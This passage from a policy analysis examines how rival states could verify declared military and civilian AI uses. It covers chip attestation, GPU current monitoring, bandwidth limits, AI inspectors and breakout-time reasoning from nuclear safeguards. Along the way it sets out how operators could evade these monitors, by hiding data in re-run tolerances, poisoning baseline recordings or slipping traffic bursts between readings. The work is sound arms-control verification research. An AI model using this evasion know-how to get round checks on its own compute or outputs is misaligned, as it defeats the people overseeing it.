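The data goes to a sealed facility for checking, not to the rival. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of this facility to others. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and secure its computers, while the prover monitors everything that leaves. The computers would confirm the hash, run Model A on the officer's request and compare the new answer with the one that left the data centre. They would then release only what the two states had agreed on in advance, which could be as little as "match" or "no match". If the result was a match, the rival would learn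 that Model A had written the answer, but nothing about fuel pumps.

Neither state has to trust the other's processors. The device contains passive optical splitters, simple parts that divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. Company B can use them to see every hash sent to the rival, recalculate it and confirm that nothing else was sent. The rival can use the splitters to check that Company B has not altered the hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so that neither can use them to send a message.

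Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's external links would add less than 0.01% to its cost, and that taps on the much heavier traffic between machines inside would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. Stock exchanges, including Germany's, already use similar equipment to record trading.

But this is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it needs testing on real equipment. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, but they point to existing devices that perform parts of the job at full speed.

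The re-run also has to give the same answer as the original. This is difficult because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. That order may change with the number of requests they are handling together. A verifier that tolerates small differences gives the operator some room to hide information in the answers. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues put the worst case at about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, assuming the cluster is running at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Verifiers may eventually not need to tolerate these differences, since exact repetition is already possible if the operator logs the relevant settings, and in 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software intended to make it practical on a large scale.

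A more basic limitation is that a tap at the edge of the building only makes the results of an undeclared job harder to get out, and does not stop the job from running. This is a strong obstacle for someone who has secretly trained a model and needs to move a terabyte of weights, but a weak one for an intelligence agency, because a ship's location fits into a few characters. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can block every bit, and suggest extra checks on how busy the chips are. They also assume that inspectors have closed off every other way out, including radio signals and the power lines.

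### Chips that certify their own work

The signature that Harack and colleagues mention is the best-known form of workload attestation. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can then use a secret key stored in the chip to sign a certificate for each job. According to Baker and colleagues, a certificate could record that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular request, and developers have already released a limited version. The software might also prevent the operator from skipping or deleting certificates, although this needs more research.

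A related feature, confidential computing, lets several parties combine secret data for an agreed purpose without showing it to one another. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

Attestation is attractive because it is more precise than taps and power sensors, which have to infer a chip's work from outside. The chip has direct access to the code and data, so a certificate could cover the small jobs that matter for declarations of use.

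Hardware evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it, and in most current designs the manufacturer decides which software is approved. An American verifier inspecting a Chinese data centre might have to rely on Huawei, and a Chinese verifier inspecting an American one might have to rely on Nvidia. Each would suspect that the chips had a hidden flaw the other government knew how to exploit. Inspecting the chips may not remove that suspicion. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture was sufficient against a highly capable state.

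The security record of such features is also mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. The prover would have the chips in its own building and plenty of time to look for more vulnerabilities. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

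These problems matter less between a company and its own government, which may trust the same supplier. Between rivals, a certificate would be more useful alongside a re-run in the sealed facility. A state that wanted to lie would then have to defeat both the chip and the facility.

### Reading a chip's work from its electricity supply

The best experimental evidence comes from a simpler method, measuring the current a chip draws. Training and inference make the chip work in different patterns, which affect the current. A verifier can measure it from outside with its own sensor, and the chip needs no special features.

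Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether current measurements could confirm a declared workload on one Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for AI. In the test scenario, an operator had declared that the chip would only run inference or sit idle, but might secretly use it for training. Kimpson clamped a sensor to one of the chip's supply cables and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, running inference or training. Some of the training was open, and some was hidden in one of five ways, such as alternating it with inference in short bursts.

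The detection software learned only from the permitted activities of sitting idle, reading prompts and generating text. It divided the recording into five-second windows and flagged any that differed too much from those activities. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were flagged. Because the software treated everything undeclared as suspicious, Kimpson did not have to give it examples of cheating.

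The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training hidden in any of the five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted bursts of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into declared inference. The software detected all 188 complete bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weak evidence about inference, because the chip was idle for about 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The alarm came during that idle time. There were no alarms in the 28 minutes of inference, but with so short a recording the true rate during inference could still be about six an hour. None of the declared work that day involved reading prompts, so the false-alarm rate for that is unknown. Kimpson also tested most of the hiding methods on recordings from the development stage, and the test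 day covered only the alternating bursts.

The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the verifier forgets to include a permitted activity, the mistake is usually obvious. When idle time was left out, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Secret training by the operator during the recording is more dangerous, because the software can come to classify training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. Sometimes a small amount of training during the recording was enough to cause this.

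The absence of alarms therefore does not show that the monitor is working. Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the recording and to test the monitor regularly with training jobs that closely resemble the permitted work. They should also record on several days, because in a rough check, software that had learned from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the same activity on other days. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a sample warhead, where the hard part is proving that the sample is real.

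The experiment was also small. The model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, whereas developers spread frontier models across many. Kimpson did not test one sensor on several chips, or an operator who studied the detector and adapted to it. The declared work was one model doing a few things. A company that serves many models to many customers would have to record every kind of permitted work, and this experiment does not show how well the method would handle that variety.

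Kimpson describes two earlier studies from 2026 that instead used labelled examples to teach software to tell training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp also measured current, and reached 97% accuracy on model families that were new to the software. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that chips report about themselves, and reached 98% across nine types of chip. Their method needs no extra sensors, but a rival would have to trust the readings.

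Both detectors did much worse against some disguises they had not been trained on. For one type of disguised fine-tuning, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48% and 88%, although a second test raised it back to at least 98%. Kimpson's recordings did not include this disguise, so the newer method's near-perfect score does not show that it would detect it.

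Kimpson also trained two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on their data and tested them on the new recordings. One completely missed a hidden training run, and the other caught it but also labelled all the permitted prompt-reading as training. A detector that works well in one laboratory may therefore fail on another operator's chips, which is a reason to record each operator's permitted work directly.

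Measurements of electrical current are more useful when combined with re-runs. Kimpson reports that in another study, with Baker and Graham, the estimate of how much computing an operator could be hiding became much more precise once the verifier could repeat the declared work. But putting a sensor on every AI chip would take millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest using one per rack of machines instead, which would be cheaper but less accurate.

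### What hardware evidence leaves out

The table applies these methods to the navy's declaration. It assumes that they work as their designers intend.

| What the navy declares | Hardware evidence for it | What a rival still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4 of Model A | A re-run of sampled requests, or a certificate from the chip | Whether other copies run at hidden sites |
| Inference only | The current that the chips draw | What the inference was for |
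| 400 supply officers | None | Who was using each login |
| Summaries of stock and repair reports | The sampled requests and answers, if someone reads them | Why the officer wanted the summary |
| A connection to the supply database only | Traffic in and out of the data centre | What the navy keeps in that database |
| An officer's signature on each order | None | Whether the officer read the order first |

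Hardware evidence is strongest for showing which model is running and what type of job it is doing, but these facts are closer to capability and computing power than to use. Kimpson's method could probably detect that a chip had started training. It would probably miss Model A's switch from processing stock reports to processing intercepted messages of the same length, because the chip would be doing much the same calculations. Kimpson did not test that kind of change.

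Reading the requests would reveal a switch to intercepted messages. But Harack and colleagues point out that a network's defender and its attacker may send a model the same request. A perfect re-run would confirm the transcript either way, without showing which of them sent the request.

### AI inspectors

One proposal is to put an AI inspector in the sealed facility to judge what the requests are about. Baker and colleagues compare this with using ordinary software or human inspectors. Ordinary software can apply fixed tests, but its designers have to foresee everything it should look for. Human inspectors can follow up on something odd, but they can't forget what they have read, though states could limit what they see or even keep volunteers in physical isolation. An AI inspector could follow up as a human would and then have its memory erased. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was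 unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to do this.

In the navy's case, the inspector might read a sample of requests, ask for others from the same login, and check the ships' names against the repair schedule. It would return one of a few agreed answers, such as "consistent with the declaration" or "needs investigation". It could easily notice if a supposed supply officer was summarising intercepted radio traffic.

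The two states would first have to agree on a model to act as inspector, and each might suspect that the other's model would overlook certain things or pass on secrets. Each could run its own inspector on the same records, but they would then need a way to settle disagreements, which will be more common in judgements about purpose than in comparisons of hashes.

The states would also have to decide how much the prover may know about the inspector. If the navy had a copy, it could try different wordings until a forbidden request passed. If the rival kept the inspector secret, the navy could not be sure what the inspector was checking for. Baker and colleagues note that a prover can protect itself by limiting the output to very little information, such as a pass or a fail. But even that result can be valuable to the rival if the inspector is secretly checking whether the fleet is about to sail.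 The states could agree on the questions and keep only some of the test methods secret.

A verdict of "needs investigation" would bring back the problem of false alarms. If the inspector had misunderstood an abbreviation, the navy could prove this only by showing the request. Baker and colleagues list steps that a verifier could take when the evidence is ambiguous, from asking for clarification to demanding a temporary shutdown of the chips. Each step burdens the prover more than the one before, so frequent false alarms could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping.

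Better AI models would reduce these errors, but an inspector can't find a purpose that the records don't contain. To tell a network's defender from its attacker, the inspector would need to know who the user was, whether the network's owner had given permission and what happened afterwards. For the navy, it would need staff lists, orders and ship movements, which are much more sensitive than the requests. Even then, it might not be able to tell a routine repair from preparation for war.

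## How fast a declared use can be changed

Even if an inspector could confirm that the navy was using Model A only to manage supplies, the navy could give the model to its targeting staff the next morning. How much this matters to a rival depends on how long the navy would need to benefit from the change and how quickly the rival could find out and react.

### When a warning is useful

Moving the model to its new use (the repurposing latency) is only part of the breakout time, which runs from the decision to switch until there is a result that matters. A rival gets useful warning only if the breakout time is longer than the time it needs to detect the change and respond. The difference is the warning margin:

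W = B − (D + R)

Here B is the breakout time, D is the time from the decision until the rival is sure enough to act, and R is the time from then until its response takes effect. If a breakout takes 100 days, detection takes 30 and the response takes 50, the rival has a margin of 20 days. If detection takes 60 days instead, the margin is −10 days and the response comes too late.

A rival can shorten D by checking more often and R by preparing its response in advance. But it can't change B unilaterally, because B depends on what the other state has already built and learned. Agreements meant to give warning are therefore often designed to lengthen B.

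### How nuclear inspectors measure warning

The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, has used this kind of reasoning since the 1970s. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) quotes the agency's goals for how soon inspectors should notice missing material.

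| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA bases its conversion times on the cautious assumption that the state already has every facility it needs, has practised with dummy parts and has finished all the non-nuclear components. It assumes this because inspectors can't rule out that a state has made such preparations in secret.

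Cochran considers the shortest conversion time realistic because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state that made the parts in 10 days could finish them 20 days before inspectors noticed anything, even if the inspectors met their one-month goal. The IAEA's figures leave out transport and final assembly, which would add some time. Cochran also argues that a month is too short for diplomacy, and that inspections are less frequent than the goals require because the agency lacks money and some members resist.

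The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to lengthen the breakout time itself. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework, gives Iran's breakout time as two to three months and says the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. The surplus centrifuges would go into storage under IAEA monitoring. The stock mattered because most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. By the time uranium reaches 20% uranium-235, about 90% of the work towards weapons-grade material is done, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

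Critics disagreed about whether a year was long enough. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a republished newspaper article by Michael Hayden, Olli Heinonen and Ray Takeyh, argues that it might not be, because American agencies could need months to confirm a violation before anyone presented the president with a case for action. Crisis Group countered that the United States could launch air strikes within days, so it made little practical difference whether breakout took 6, 12 or 24 months. But a rival needs time to detect a violation as well as to respond to it, and Crisis Group's argument covers only the response. If confirming a violation took six months, a three-month breakout would succeed even if air strikes could be launched within days.

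A single breakout figure can also mislead. In the Iranian debate, it measured the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. The Arms Control Association reports that former US officials thought building the bomb could take about another year. The figure also measures what a state could do, not what it intends. Iran's breakout time had fallen to three to six months by June 2020, but American intelligence saw no decision to build a weapon.

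A short breakout time can be dangerous for the state that has it. In July 2024, the US secretary of state said Iran's was probably one to two weeks. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026), Iran had hoped that its ability to build a bomb quickly would deter attack, but that ability invited one instead. Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. This is one case, and Iran's conventional forces had weakened badly by then. But it suggests that a state whose AI could switch to military work overnight might also have reason to want a slower switch, since a rival that expects no warning may decide to act first.

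### What slows a switch to military use

Hickey's conversion costs for a switch to military use include research, hardware, testing, compatibility work and staff retraining. He does not estimate how long any step takes.

The table gives rough times for the main steps. The first five are illustrative estimates.

| Step | Rough time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change who has access | Minutes to hours | An administrator adds accounts, and nothing physical changes |
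| Adapt the model with new data | Days to weeks | Fine-tuning is cheap, but collecting and labelling secret data may not be |
| Connect it to military data and software | Hours to months | Fast if the model is already on the right network, slow if officials must first approve and install it |
| Test it | Days to months | Depends on how many errors the user will accept |
| Train staff | Days to months | Depends on how much their work changes |
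| Move existing chips from customers to research | Hours to days | The same chips can do both jobs |
| Add a new data centre | 4–12 months | Recent construction times |

The best evidence is on how long new data centres take to build. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. There is also some evidence on how quickly existing chips can switch uses. In Kimpson's experiment with electrical current, a single chip running a small model alternated between answering requests and training in bursts as short as five seconds. A large training run needs thousands of chips on a fast network, along with the right software and data, so a few days is a more cautious estimate for switching to one.

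Several of these steps can happen at the same time, and a state in a hurry can skip some of them. A navy might test a targeting system for months in peacetime, because a mistake could kill civilians or start a war, but accept a poorly tested one if it expected an attack within a week. Breakout time therefore depends partly on how much risk the state will take, which a rival can't measure.

### How much military work gains from civilian progress

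Hickey's ratio divides a model's improvement at military tasks by its improvement at commercial ones, so a model that becomes 10% better at commercial tasks and 2% better at military ones scores 0.2. In 2024 he judged the ratio low and called the military integration of foundation models "very limited". Armed forces would have to test the models and retrain people before they could benefit from commercial improvements.

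He also expected the ratio to depend on who pays. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early American chip company, once got up to 95% of its revenue from the military or NASA, so its products were more likely to suit military needs. In 2024, frontier AI companies earned their money from civilian customers, which kept the ratio lower.

"Very limited" no longer describes the United States. The War Department has brought commercial models onto classified networks, defence intelligence analysts use commercial AI tools, and a commercial model reportedly supported American targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. This is good evidence that the American armed forces have already done much of the connecting, testing and training that Hickey expected to slow them down. It is weaker evidence about the ratio, because nobody has shown how much military work improves each time a commercial model does. It is also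 little evidence about other countries.

The ratio and the latency can change separately. A model might be only slightly useful for targeting but available to the targeting staff within an hour. But once the staff use one version every day, replacing it with a better one may take only a software update. Each commercial release could then strengthen the armed forces without adding a connection or user that a rival could notice.

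### Three cases

The table below applies the warning margin to a cyber operation, targeting support, and a switch of chips to AI research. All the times are illustrative. The breakout times for AI research come from a model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), and the rest are invented.

| Case | Repurposing latency | Breakout time | Detection | Response | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
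| Cyber operation against a network the attacker has already studied | 1 hour | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | −60 hours |
| Targeting support, with no preparation | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | +3 weeks |
| Targeting support, prepared in advance | 1 day | 3 days | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | −46 days |
| Chips moved to AI research, at the start of a pause | 3 days | 12 months | 1 month | 3 months | +8 months |
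| Chips moved to AI research, two years into the pause | 3 days | 5.7 months | 1 month | 3 months | +1.7 months |

In the cyber case, a company's model writes software for commercial customers, and the state gives a military hacking unit access to it. The unit finds a flaw in the rival's network and breaks in within 12 hours. The rival checks the company's log once a day, then needs two days to repair the flaw or disconnect the network. Even if the rival noticed the new users immediately, it would finish 36 hours after the break-in.

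Even with better checking, the rival would therefore have to cut its response time to less than 12 hours or repair the flaw before anyone attacked. Hickey adds that a state may enter a network for defensive reasons and later use the same access to attack. In that case, the slowest part of the operation could be over before the state broke its declaration.

The 12 hours also depend on what the attacker wants. Stealing files may take one night, but disabling a power grid could take months of study, and people with the right knowledge might be harder to find than a capable model. A rival would need to know which result it fears to estimate how much warning it had.

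To use a model for targeting support when it has only processed stock reports, the navy needs sensor data, a connection to its command network, tests and trained officers. If this takes ten weeks, a rival that checks once a month and needs three weeks to move its ships and change their routines has three weeks to spare. Weekly checks would give it six weeks.

The margin disappears if the navy has prepared. Its officers might have trained on an older system, and its engineers might have built the connection and left it switched off. The navy could then begin using Model A for targeting within a day and have a useful list of targets within three. Even with weekly checks, the rival would be 25 days too late. An inspector who followed the IAEA's practice would plan for this case, because a state can often prepare in secret. For the United States, the spread of commercial models through classified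 networks also makes this the more realistic case.

In the research case, Gan imagines two states that have agreed to stop developing stronger models. Both may still serve customers and do safety research, which use the same kinds of chips as the forbidden work. The weaker state, six months behind, secretly resumes development while the leader remains paused. At the start of the pause, the weaker state would need 12 months to reach the leader's level.

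The switch takes days, but the breakout takes months because research takes time even with plenty of chips. Gan assumes that doubling the pace of research requires four times the computing power. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that had agreed to slow down used 20% of its computing power for research into new capabilities and 51% for customers. Moving all the customers' share to research would give it about 3.6 times as much computing power for research, but under Gan's assumption the research would go only about 1.9 times as fast. Its customers would also notice when the service stopped. A state that wanted to hide the switch would have to move fewer chips and accept a smaller gain, although that gain would depend on how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

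Both states keep adding chips during Gan's pause, with computing power doubling every six months, so a secret project gets faster the longer the pause lasts. After two years, the weaker state would need 5.74 months to catch up, and the rival's margin in the table falls from eight months to less than two. A state that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months from the start, leaving a margin of less than two weeks.

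Gan also finds that a positive margin may not be enough to sustain an agreement. The less time a state has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, one of the proposals Gan examines, has a five-year pause. The dates depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, so the general pattern is more reliable than the numbers.

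The response time in this case also depends on what the rival has ready. If it has enough chips, it can return them to research about as quickly as the cheating state did. If it first has to build a data centre that takes 12 months to complete, its margin at the start of the pause falls from eight months to minus one month.

### Whether a fast switch makes disclosure useless

One objection to declarations of use is that a state can change the use overnight, so a rival can't infer today's use from yesterday's declaration. The objection is strong where the capability is entirely software. An intelligence agency that already holds a million intercepted messages needs only a login to start summarising them with a hospital's model. The agency starts to gain useful intelligence within hours, and the rival may have no way to reverse that gain.

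The objection is weaker where the new use also requires something the state can't obtain overnight. A model can't fire at a ship unless someone has connected it to a weapon, and Hickey's example of the Aegis defence system shows how much the hardware limits what the software can do. A model that sorts sonar recordings needs recordings of the right submarines, which a navy may take years to collect. Commanders who don't trust a model may also ignore its advice until they have used it in exercises.

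*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes the related argument that when states check an agreement almost in real time, either side can abandon the rules as soon as the other breaks them. Cheating would then bring a decisive advantage only if the cheater could finish very quickly, perhaps within hours. The argument holds only if the other side has an effective response, which is more plausible for a race to build better models than for a cyberattack on a hospital.

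Preparation is a more serious problem for declarations than the speed of the switch. A navy could collect targeting data, build a connection and train its officers while truthfully declaring that Model A only orders spare parts. When it changed the use, the slow steps would already be done. A declaration meant to give warning should therefore cover current use and also preparations, such as connections that are installed but switched off, and exercises in a forbidden task. The navy may be reluctant to disclose these preparations, since they reveal its plans for war.

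A declaration with a negative margin still has some value, but the rival can't rely on it for timely warning. The rival has to defend itself in advance against the uses that could change fastest, and can reserve its monitoring for uses where a warning would arrive in time.

### Making the switch slower

States could slow a switch by putting surplus chips in monitored storage, as Iran did with centrifuges under its nuclear deal. A state would then have to remove the chips before it could use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests developing chips that can only run inference, and using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, which inspectors would watch closely. An operator who wanted to use the model on a military network would first have to get the weights out of that data centre.

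Notice periods are cheaper but depend on states being honest. The sample declaration requires 30 days' notice of any new class of user, purpose or connection. Finke recommends four months' notice before a state leaves an agreement to limit AI development. The fastest construction of a data centre took the same time, so a state that withdraws because an outsider has started building one could still stay ahead. Four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. A state that planned to cheat would give no notice, but its rival could then treat any undeclared change as a breach without proving its purpose.

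The best-tested way to slow a switch from serving customers to training is to limit the bandwidth between chips (the amount of data they can exchange each second). A data centre would divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links within each group and slow links between groups.

Training a large model requires far more communication between its copies than inference does. During training, a developer runs many copies at once on different data, and after each step the copies must exchange long lists of adjustments to the weights. When the model is only answering customers, each copy can work alone, exchanging little more than the text of requests and answers.

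Groups of chips training a large model exchange far more data than groups generating text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of adjustments takes up about 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts 10 seconds, each group has to send and receive more than 250 gigabytes a second in total. A group of 72 chips that is only generating text needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, less than 1/100,000 as much.

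Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two linked machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. They measured the traffic between the machines during several kinds of work and proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes a second on average |
| Training designed to communicate less | Mostly none, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second |
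| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

The training designed to communicate less used a method called DiLoCo, in which each machine trained separately for 500 steps before sharing its results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training easily, because its bursts of traffic were far above anything inference produced.

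Without an alarm from the monitor, however, the limit would have delayed this small training run by only about a day. At 1 megabyte a second, DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours to send, compared with nearly four months for the ordinary run's 10 terabytes. A large model would be much harder to train in this way. Sending one set of adjustments for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take about two weeks, after perhaps an hour and a half of training. Limits on bandwidth are much better at stopping a state from building a new frontier model than from fine-tuning a small one, because the fine-tuning could be done within a single group of chips, without sending data over the limited connection.

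The experiment leaves other gaps. It used only four chips, too few to represent a data centre well, and the monitor was software running on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify its readings. The monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so an operator could hide short bursts of traffic between readings, though a separate alarm would sound once the total reached 2 gigabytes in an hour. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to allow for occasional large transfers in one direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe a concurrent prototype by Amodo that limits the traffic with separate network processors, which may be a step towards a version that is harder to cheat.

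Changes in training methods could also weaken the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference with a small amount of ordinary training, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. The omission of reinforcement learning is especially important because it can greatly improve a model after its first stage of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that better ways to train across slow connections, together with faster chips, will let the same amount of computing fit into smaller sites and even consumer hardware, where inspectors are less likely to find it.

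Limits on bandwidth would not slow a switch from one use of inference to another. A question about where a warship will be tomorrow contains about as much text as a question about its fuel pumps, and both stay far below the limit. In the three cases, the limit could lengthen the breakout time for AI research but would not change the times for cyber operations or targeting. A rival that feared those uses would have to slow other steps, for example by insisting that the navy keep Model A off every network that carries sensor data.

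## National-security exemptions and the uses rivals most want to see

None of the main AI disclosure laws would make the navy reveal which networks it has put Model A on. Several governments now require developers or public bodies to disclose something about how people use AI, but they exempt most military and intelligence work. For example, the US government's public list of its AI uses includes "Summarization of Clinical Data" at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but an intelligence agency that used the same model to summarise intercepted messages would not have to list it.

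### What the laws leave out

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. Recital 24 gives three reasons: EU treaties leave national security to the member states, international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force, and security agencies have their own operational needs and national rules.

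If Company B sold Model A to both hospitals and navies, it would have to comply with the Act as a supplier, but a navy's use of the model would still be exempt. The same applies if a navy adopts a product meant only for civilians. A foreign reader could therefore learn how Company B describes Model A to its civilian customers without learning that a navy is also a customer. If a police force borrows a military system, the Act covers that system while the police use it. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog adds that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which isn't.

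The Act's first substantive amendment left the exclusion in place. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence unconditionally, which the European Commission (2025) attributes to the Council's founding statute. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, and the EU became its first Party in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force. In September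 the Council mentioned only the EU's, so it was apparently not yet in force. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only later, with the consent of every Party.

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The latest covers 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies report much of what a declaration of use would contain, such as the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its supplier and whether it is in operation yet. But the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies may leave out any AI that is part of a national security system. The Energy Department, which maintains US nuclear warheads, reported 340 uses under that rule.

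California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish the intended uses of each new frontier model and any general restrictions on its use, but not the names of customers. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

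New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same redaction rule and exclusion. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. The measures don't apply to a company or institute that develops a model without offering it to the public, so a military exemption is hardly necessary. A Chinese company could supply a model to the army on a private network without registering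 it under these rules.

### What a rival could learn about each use

The table shows how these laws apply to six kinds of use. Its ratings of a rival's concern are judgements and would vary by rival and over time.

| Use | How much a rival is likely to care | What the laws bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Very much, since an error could start a nuclear war | Nothing |
| Targeting | Very much, since AI might find forces faster than they can move | Nothing |
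| Cyber operations | A lot, since attacks give little warning | Nothing about attacks; US civilian agencies certify in general terms that they use AI to protect their own systems |
| Intelligence analysis | A lot, since it affects what the state can find out | Nothing |
| Military logistics | Moderately, since unusual activity may mean preparation for war | Nothing |
| Civilian services | A little, mainly to learn what normal use looks like | A good deal in the United States; the EU has postponed many of its duties |

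The first four are realistic concerns. Shoker and colleagues included all of them in a 2024 list of military tasks that language models could take on, although they were describing possible uses, not actual ones by any state.

A US civilian agency has to report AI that identifies and catalogues items in a storage room, but a navy using AI to do the same with spare parts doesn't. Even the civilian entries can lack detail, because the guidance lets agencies report 20 routine uses collectively, including writing code and summarising long reports. A reader learns that an agency uses AI for these tasks, but not how often or for which offices.

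Legislators wrote these laws to protect citizens and consumers, so they would do little to reassure a foreign military. A rival that relied on them would learn in detail about the uses it fears least.

### The Maven case

Most public knowledge of military AI comes from journalists, companies and officials. Palantir, an American software company, supplies the US armed forces with Maven, a system that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find targets. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported by mid-February 2026 that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude through its contract with Palantir.

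The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

AI's role in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

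None of this became public through a disclosure law. The federal inventory published in April mentions Claude 25 times, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, but Maven was exempt. California's law might not apply even if Claude did contribute to the deaths at Minab. The toll exceeds the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the law's definition covers a killing by a model only where no human meaningfully oversees it, and it excludes lawful federal activity. A full account would have to establish, among other things, how closely anyone oversaw the system and whether the strike was lawful.

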